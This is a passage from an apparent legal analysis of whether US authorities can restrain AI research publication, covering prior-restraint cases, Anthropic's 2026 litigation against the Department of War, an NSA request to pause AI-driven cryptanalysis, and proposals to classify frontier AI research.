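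The First Amendment also limits such prosecutions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Courts give less protection to detailed instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Without proof of such intent, a court would have trouble distinguishing the manual from a chemistry textbook that a poisoner used.

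Criminal liability therefore depends largely on the publisher's intent, while an injunction depends on what the publication would do. Although courts are normally much more suspicious of prior restraints, the government might find it easier to stop a well-meaning scientist from publishing a truly dangerous recipe than to punish the scientist afterwards.

### How injunctions fail in practice

An injunction binds the people named in it and anyone acting together with them. The *Press Connection* was free to print Hansen's letter because no order covered it. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, which appeared in *The Progressive* that November, counted more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that had revealed some of the supposedly secret material. The lawsuit may have made things worse for the government by revealing that Morland had got something right.

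A file online is even harder to contain. In 2008 a Swiss bank persuaded a federal judge in California to order the WikiLeaks web address disabled. Copies of the site stayed up at other addresses, and the judge lifted the order two weeks later. In 2020 another judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, although he thought Bolton had probably broken his secrecy agreement. By then the publisher had shipped more than 200,000 copies.

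An injunction might work better against an AI company while only a few employees know a training method and the weights are still on the company's servers, because there are no copies outside the company. The government's main difficulty would be finding out in time. White observed that publication normally happens before officials can stop it. In 1979 they had a chance only because the magazine sent them the article. A developer that gives an agency early access to a model or a draft paper provides a similar warning.

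Even a temporary order might achieve what officials want. The restraints on the newspapers in 1971 lasted about two weeks, but court orders blocked Morland's article for more than half a year. A delay that long could greatly help a government trying to protect a lead in AI.

### The running example

A court would very probably refuse a lasting injunction against the company's paper and source code, because the method could cause harm only through other people's later decisions and Congress has not authorized injunctions against AI research. A judge might still order a delay of days or weeks while considering the government's evidence. The weights are less protected, because a court that did not regard them as speech would not apply Stewart's test, but the government would still need a legal basis for an order. After publishing, the company would face little risk of prosecution under the espionage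 laws or section 842(p), since it holds no government secrets and is not teaching anyone to make a weapon.

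## How far US courts defer to national-security claims

Judges usually have no way to check whether a publication would harm national security. Officials predict what a foreign government or a terrorist group would do with the information, and the judge decides how much weight to give their prediction. Lawyers call this deference, and it can decide a case whatever the level of scrutiny. Suppose officials say that a new training method would bring a Chinese laboratory a year closer to the best American models. A judge who believes them will probably find that the government has a compelling interest and that only a ban would protect it. The government would lose under the same test if the judge asked for evidence and found little more than a guess.

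In the Pentagon Papers case, the justices wanted near-certainty of harm before they would stop a newspaper from publishing. The Supreme Court has accepted much less certainty in cases that did not involve a prior restraint.

### Teaching international law to the PKK

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. Support includes money and weapons, as well as "training", "service" and "expert advice or assistance". In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a challenge to this law from plaintiffs who had sued before being charged. One was a human rights group that wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish government, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the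 United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to give similar help to the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued for intermediate scrutiny because, it said, the law against materially supporting terrorist groups regulated conduct and restricted speech only incidentally. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, because the plaintiffs wanted to talk to these groups and whether that was a crime "depends on what they say". The law prohibited teaching the groups a specific skill but allowed sharing general knowledge with them. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test, and in 2015 it cited the case as a rare one in which a law survived strict scrutiny.

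The law survived largely because the majority trusted Congress and the executive. Congress had found that such groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit crimes, and a State Department official agreed in sworn evidence. Roberts himself suggested that the PKK might use peace talks to buy time before new attacks, or that training might lend it legitimacy that helped it recruit. He wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

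Justice Breyer, who dissented with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, wanted specific evidence that lessons in peaceful negotiation would do harm. The PKK could use donated money to buy guns, but it could hardly use a lesson on petitioning the United Nations that way. He also thought the argument about legitimacy had no natural limit, since a newspaper article praising a group might also make it look legitimate. He would have limited the crime to people who knew or intended that their help would further terrorist acts. Breyer read his dissent aloud, which justices seldom do, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups*.

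The majority limited its ruling. The law applies only to work done in coordination with a designated group or under its direction, so people may still praise the PKK or even join it. Roberts also wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could forbid the same help to domestic organizations.

### A foreign AI laboratory compared with the whole world

Advising a foreign AI laboratory looks similar in some ways to the conduct in the PKK case. An American engineer who spends a week teaching a laboratory in Shanghai to train models more cheaply is working directly with a foreign organization and teaching it a specific skill. The link to harm may even be closer than in the PKK case, because the laboratory could use that skill itself to build a more capable model.

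But Congress has not found that any help to a foreign AI company leads to violence, and most such companies mainly sell ordinary products. If officials had imposed sanctions on the laboratory, they would be relying on the executive's judgment alone. In *Rona v. Trump*, such a judgment was not enough to justify restricting legal advice.

The decision does not cover publishing to the world, because an author who posts a paper on a public website has not coordinated with the laboratory in Shanghai that reads it. Roberts declined to endorse a ban on independent speech "even if the government were to show that such speech benefits foreign terrorist organizations". He thus anticipated the argument the government could make, that the laboratory learns the same thing whether or not the author coordinates with it.

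### The 2025 TikTok decision

In April 2024, Congress made it unlawful for American companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Judges had blocked President Trump's 2020 attempt to impose similar restrictions under emergency powers, but the US Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and classed the law as content-neutral. TikTok could not escape the law by changing the app's content, and the government wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to speech. Courts are often suspicious of a law that names one speaker, but the justices thought that Chinese control and the large amount of data justified treating TikTok differently. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

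TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get it. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. The government had evidence that China had spent years building datasets on Americans, and it did not have to prove that China had ever taken data from TikTok. The Court also left the choice of remedy to Congress, although TikTok had proposed milder ones, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing.

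The D.C. Circuit had also upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny, a more demanding test, applied. It also accepted a second justification, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Supreme Court avoided that argument, which depends much more on the content of speech, by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but voted to uphold it anyway, partly because officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok over alternatives. With that much evidence, the level of scrutiny seems to have made little difference.

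A ban on an AI paper would be harder to defend this way, because a paper on training methods is dangerous only for what readers learn from it, while collecting a user's contacts is harmful whatever videos the user watches. A restriction on model weights is closer to the TikTok law, since officials could say they are concerned with what a foreign government can do with the model, not with any message. However, the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

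### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

One court reached the opposite result in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War. The dispute concerned military contracts, not publication. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give them up.

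The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The statute he used, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines that term as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system.

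Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, blocked all three measures on March 26. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. On August 27, after the government had produced its records, Lin confirmed most of that preliminary ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements, and it failed to do so.

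Several facts persuaded Lin that security was not the real reason:

- Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
- Michael's four-page memorandum complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.
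- The day after the designation became final, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
- Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and the government eventually offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she quoted Roberts's statement in *Humanitarian Law Project* that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Her ruling was also easier to justify because the government's claim could be checked, unlike the prediction in that case about what the PKK would do with legal training. Engineers can establish whether a company has access to a model running on military computers.

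Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the related case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's order allows, but it does not explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

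### The parallel case in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend the exclusion on April 8. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

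On September 25, the court ruled two to one for the government, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation. The Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same one Lin had found unconvincing a month before.

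The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes and orders. Lin considered a ban on dealings unrelated to military work, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Even so, much of the difference between the rulings seems to come from how much each court trusted the Pentagon.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request still appeared to be pending in late November.

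### What makes judges more or less trusting

Findings by Congress help the government most. The government had them in both of its Supreme Court victories, and in the TikTok opinion the Court wrote of deferring to Congress's predictions in particular. An official who sends a company a letter, or asks a judge for an injunction, usually has no such finding about AI. The D.C. Circuit did defer to a single cabinet secretary, but he was deciding what his own department should use. A court would have less reason to defer to an order about what a private company may publish.

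Specific evidence strengthens the government's case, though *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that it can win with fairly general evidence when Congress has addressed the issue and the recipients of the support are terrorists. An AI case would probably require more specific evidence. Officials might have to show which laboratories lack the method they want to restrict, how much it would help those laboratories and how soon.

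Some of the government's evidence would be secret. In the TikTok case, the government gave the courts classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court decided the case without that material, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns", but the Court did not forbid judges to use it. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown the sensor maker Hesai the unclassified part of its case and let the company respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". The court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, as Lin notes, so a company can win a procedural challenge and still remain under the restriction.

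Courts defer more to national-security claims when a foreign adversary controls the speaker or receives the speaker's help. When an American company publishes on its own initiative, a foreign adversary is only one of many possible readers.

Unequal treatment makes judges suspicious. The government may deal with one part of a problem at a time, and it may single out a company that differs from its competitors in a relevant way, as TikTok did. In Lin's court, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials who blocked one laboratory's paper but ignored a similar one from a rival would have to explain why.

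The government can lose most of the deference it would otherwise receive if there is evidence of a hidden motive, but a few angry remarks are not enough. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions against a presidential order. The hostile comments were in talking points that accompanied the order, and the court thought the president would have issued it anyway for security reasons. By contrast, Hegseth and Trump put their complaints about Anthropic in the orders themselves.

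### The running example

A court would probably defer less to officials trying to stop the company's paper than the Supreme Court did in either of its two cases, because Congress has made no finding about efficient training methods and the company is American and is publishing to everyone. Officials would need to explain in detail how the method adds to what foreign laboratories can already do, preferably in a form that the company could see and answer. They could expect more deference on the weights if the court treated the restriction as content-neutral. They could expect less on all three items if they had let a competitor publish similar work or had attacked the company for its opinions.

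## The 2026 request to pause AI research on breaking encryption

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked leading AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and at least some of them apparently agreed. No official has published an order or named a statute. Nobody appears to have sued, and judges can weigh the government's reasons only if someone does.

### From private talks to public warnings

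AI companies were still publishing such work openly in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. But according to VandeHei, the companies had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

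The most detailed account of the pauses is a Reuters report of December 6, based on two anonymous sources and carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It dates Google's pause to November. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. OpenAI had also paused.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to Faisal's (2026) account of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

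On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods, and they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, which suggests they were reluctant to stop work.

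### Where the accounts differ

The most important question for a lawyer is whether the companies were asked or ordered to limit their research. Reuters and the New York Times described a request, while Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the NSA had "directed" the three companies to limit their research and that the agency's legal authority was unclear. "Request" seems the safer word because the reports with their own sources use it and nobody has produced a directive.

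The dates also don't quite fit together. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates an "order" to stop to the week before December 6 but says Anthropic stopped in October. An order in late November or December can't have caused that pause, so Wheatley may have mistaken the date the request was first reported for the date it was made. The companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so they won't resolve the discrepancy.

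How much work stopped is also uncertain. VandeHei could not establish that every company complied. On November 30, well after its reported pause began, Anthropic published new findings on a different kind of encryption. It may have finished that research before the pause, or the pause may have covered only some subjects. The joint statement says, in the present tense, that the companies test models' cryptographic abilities before release.

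### Powers that could support the proposals

According to the Reuters report in Geo News, the NSA has shown AI companies draft rules with three main elements. People in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Commercial users would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

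A clearance gives someone access to classified information, so requiring one makes legal sense only if the work is classified. Officials can't classify a finding that a company made with its own money and keeps under its own control. But if the company agreed to do its code-breaking research for the NSA under contract, the government could classify the results and limit them to cleared staff. The small team the agency reportedly wants might work this way. Its members would then be subject to the criminal law against publishing classified information about codes, which doesn't cover a company's independent research.

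Export controls could partly replace a clearance requirement. The Commerce Department already controls some technology for breaking encryption, and the deemed-export rule extends those controls to foreign staff. The companies may have strengthened the department's legal position by deciding not to publish, because the fundamental research exclusion protects only work intended for publication. But export controls would not restrict an American mathematician who has no clearance and works only with other Americans.

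Foreign researchers would bear most of the burden under either approach. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

**Limits on commercial users.** The government could send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The new letter would rest on the untested theory that a foreign user receives an export by prompting a model. That theory is stronger when the model's answer is working attack code. Export law would not justify cutting off an American professor in Boston. IEEPA would be a poor alternative for domestic users because their questions involve no foreign property interest.

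The companies can impose such limits themselves without any legal authority. A private company does not violate the First Amendment by refusing to answer questions about ciphers, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already adding safeguards. This proposal is therefore the easiest to carry out by agreement, though it may be the hardest to impose on everyone by law.

The best existing argument for mandatory reporting rests on the Defense Production Act, because President Biden used its information-gathering power to demand safety-test results from AI developers. A company could object that this power exists to help officials manage defense production, and that a theorem about a cipher has little to do with industrial capacity. The June 2026 executive order is weaker support because it sets up voluntary access, and only to models, not mathematical findings.

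A duty to report a finding is also different from a duty to wait for approval before publishing it. The second would be a prior restraint. If a company refused to wait, the government could ask a judge for an injunction, but under Justice Stewart's test it would have to prove direct and immediate damage. Its own public statements would make that harder. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that the NSA and two other government bodies declared on December 2 that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The government might have a stronger case against a paper that contained a complete, working attack on a cipher banks still use.

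### The dispute of 1977–81

The NSA had a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university scientists began to publish strong ciphers. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society, warning that papers planned for a conference at Cornell University that October might violate the ITAR. He wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, which denied having prompted the letter. Martin Hellman of Stanford went anyway. On a university lawyer's advice, he presented two students' papers himself, because Stanford expected students to be harder to defend than a professor. Prosecutors brought no charges.

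In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel weakened the threat by telling the president's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The opinion did not rule out a narrower scheme with proper safeguards. It does not bind courts, but anyone drafting a mandatory rule for the NSA today would have to address its objections.

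In a public speech in January 1979, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, argued that unrestricted publication could help foreign governments protect their messages and could endanger American ones. He asked researchers for restraint and dialogue, and raised the possibility of legislation.

Suspicion grew in the summer of 1980, after Leonard Adleman, who had helped invent the widely used RSA encryption method, applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a research grant. The NSF told him that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected because he feared that NSA funding would give the agency control over what he published. After the dispute became public, the NSF agreed to fund the work.

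The American Council on Education, which represents universities, assembled a Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's urging. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director. The committee could only make recommendations, and the author could still publish. George Davida, who had received a secrecy order in 1978, dissented from the report because he opposed even voluntary restraints.

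Some researchers submitted papers during the 1980s, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few. The arrangement seems to have lapsed without formally ending. Its limits became clear in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. But a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. By the 1990s the government was relying on export licenses instead, and *Bernstein* and the related cases followed.

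A voluntary system could work better now, for a while. Inman had to persuade scattered professors whose careers depended on publishing, whereas the NSA today needs the cooperation of a few companies that can restrict their staff and their models. Those companies also depend on the government for contracts and export permissions, much as Xerox did. The 1981 scheme had published terms and let authors refuse, but the 2026 drafts are secret.

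### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may argue, criticize and ask for favors, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young readers. The commission thanked distributors in advance for their "cooperation", reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions, and sent the lists to the police. An officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that he was free to ignore the notices, but the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

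In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied this rule to a regulator's private conversation. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be coercion if true. The Court considered the official's power over the company, what she said, and how the company reacted, and said that a threat need not be explicit to be coercive.

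On the public evidence, the NSA's request looks more like persuasion. Nobody has reported a threat tied to cryptography research, and the agency does not license AI companies the way Vullo licensed insurers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the government's role. He predicted that officials would "set the plan and the rules of engagement" and thought they were right to claim that decision (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*).

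Anthropic was more exposed to government pressure. The Commerce Department had forced the company's newest models offline in June, and a department official later reminded companies that the department had tools to restrict their models. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, in court. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models, though the legal basis is unclear. If an NSA official mentioned any of this while asking for the pause, a court could well find coercion. The government's power alone would not be enough, because then almost every official request would be unlawful.

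*Vullo* and *Bantam* protect speech, but a pause stops research before anyone has written a paper. A court might treat running a model on a mathematical problem as conduct, like running a laboratory experiment, even if publishing the result is plainly speech. The Supreme Court has not decided how far the First Amendment protects research itself. A researcher could argue that banning research only to keep people from learning the result restricts speech at an earlier stage. That argument seems fairly strong for mathematics, because the research itself creates no physical danger.

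### Who could sue if the companies comply

A company that gave in to a threat could sue to stop further threats, but one that agreed willingly has no such claim. Challenging the NSA for exceeding its powers would also be hard, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows review only of final agency action, and a request with no legal consequences probably doesn't qualify.

Outsiders can sometimes sue even when the company won't. In *Bantam*, publishers sued over notices sent to a distributor. An academic who loses access to a model used to study ciphers is in a similar position. Democracy Now! reports that the NSA's plans would cut off such researchers.

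*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes these suits difficult. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals, or that officials were likely to cause more. The Court also held that people who want to hear someone else's censored speech can sue only if they have a specific connection to the speaker.

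An academic would therefore need evidence that the NSA caused the loss of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own reasons to block code-breaking requests, such as avoiding blame for an attack, so a court might conclude that they would have cut off access anyway. The best plaintiff might be a professor who had permission to test ciphers, lost it just after the NSA's request, and has an email from the company giving the request as the reason. Even then, an order against the NSA would not require the company to restore access.

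The companies' own cryptographers are more closely connected to the work. But their employers can lawfully assign them to other projects and hold them to confidentiality agreements, so the cryptographers too would have to show that the government had coerced their employers.

### Arguments over the pause

The first argument for restriction is that replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to move their systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan, and many organizations will be slower. Publishing an attack before they finish would make it available to criminals. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research, and a pause would leave fewer results to steal. Even after the upgrade, an attack could expose older encrypted messages, which adversaries are already collecting in the hope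 of reading them later.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that ciphers become trusted by surviving attacks and that no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. In July, before the reported pauses, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that because the world is replacing its old encryption anyway, it is a good time to learn which of the new methods are weak (quoted in Willison, 2026).

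In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds that the government has a poor record on encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and officials eventually dropped the plan. In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a US standard for generating cryptographic keys, and the standards agency then withdrew the standard. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants a weakness fixed or kept for its own use.

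The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". That is true in the long run. The government may need only a delay, but the delay looks too short. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If Chinese laboratories kept working on breaking encryption, they could erase most of the American lead in that research before many organizations had replaced their encryption.

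These objections are strong against stopping the research but much weaker against delaying publication of the methods. Both companies and Goldwasser accept some form of delay. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably draw the same distinction. If the companies can report a flaw privately and wait while others fix it, the government would struggle to show that a general halt was the least restrictive way to protect the public.

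### The running example

If officials only asked the company to delay its release, it could lawfully refuse and publish all three items. It should ask for the request and its legal basis in writing, and record any mention of export letters, contracts or investigations, because a later claim of coercion could depend on that record. If it agrees to wait, a fixed end date would help show that it still intends to publish, as the fundamental research exclusion requires.

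## Proposals for a law to classify frontier AI research

US officials have no general power to make private AI research secret, so Congress would have to grant it. The most developed proposals come from a small group of researchers who fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. One of them, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote or co-wrote all three main documents.

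### The main proposals

In an earlier proposal, made in a 2024 report for the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with possible prison terms. Congress did not act on the proposal.

Mark and Scher studied a scheme modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. It would cover sensitive research behind the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and researchers could release their findings only after the government declassified them. Anyone who published earlier would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. The study doesn't define the covered research or specify who would decide, beyond "certain government agencies." It also doesn't settle what would happen to papers already in circulation, though it notes that the basic physics of the atomic bomb was public before wartime secrecy began.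 MIRI's page for a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point, partly because the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go into much more detail. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

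- training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models, or sharply cut the computing power needed to develop them;
- ways to train a model on scattered computers outside monitored data centers;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of an international technical body would sort frontier AI research into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. The division could redraw the categories as the field changed. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities, and companies could keep running existing models. The proposal's article on research doesn't mention papers that are already public, so a professor who teaches a published method might break the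 rules if the division later prohibited it.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, developers could soon build dangerous models without crossing the limit, and eventually on consumer computers.

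*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a treaty, from whistleblowers to sting operations. Under one of them, prepublication review, laboratories whose permitted work comes close to prohibited research would submit their results to the treaty's inspectors, perhaps after software had screened them. Since the inspectors could come from other member countries, an American company might have to show unpublished results to Chinese officials. Scher takes no position on where the line between permitted and prohibited research should fall.

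The Supreme Court has long held that an agreement with another country cannot free the US government from constitutional limits. This treaty would also rely on each country to pass its own laws and punish violations, so Congress would need to write much the same statute with or without the treaty.

### Bills and ideas from officials

Recent bills deal mainly with finished models. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would make developers give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, and would fine those that don't at least $100,000 a day. Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the most powerful models to go through an Energy Department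 testing program first, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

A House bill of July 27 comes closer to secrecy law. It would create a program at the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative record for the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill counts a model's "generation of restricted data" as an "AI nuclear incident". That definition uses the existing nuclear category of restricted data rather than creating a new category for AI.

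None of these bills seems aimed at papers on training methods. The Warner bill could still affect them indirectly, because the NSA would have three weeks to study a model and ask the company to hold back the research behind it.

Officials have also considered vetting models before release. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post by the blogger thezvi, supports this for the largest models, but only with formal procedures that are hard to abuse. The NSA's draft rules on code-breaking come closer to classifying research itself, since they would require security clearances for some of the work.

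### How far nuclear secrecy is a guide

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. In 1946, when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, nearly everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked for the US government or its wartime allies. The Act gave the government ownership of fissionable material, so a physicist who learned a secret would still have lacked plutonium. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

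Private companies and universities in several countries developed frontier AI and published much of their work. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because few companies can make the best ones and large training runs need thousands of them. But researchers can make discoveries with very few. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But results from small experiments often don't hold at full scale, so a secret laboratory would still need many more chips to learn which ideas work there.

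AI is also a much broader subject than nuclear weapons design. Warhead designs have little use outside weapons, while a cheaper training method would help a hospital or a translation company as much as an army. Mark and Scher accept that secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. They cite Jack Teixeira, an airman whose leaked military secrets circulated in online chat rooms in 2023, as a sign of how easily information now gets out.

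### Whether a narrow category would work

A supporter could reply that Congress need not classify AI research in general, just as the Atomic Energy Act does not restrict most of physics. The draft treaty narrows its scope by exempting work on specific applications, but officials would struggle to tell in advance which work is exempt. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that was mainly about machine translation. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. An official who reviewed the paper before publication could easily have taken it for application research. A rule broad enough to cover it would probably also have covered hundreds of papers that led to no significant advance.

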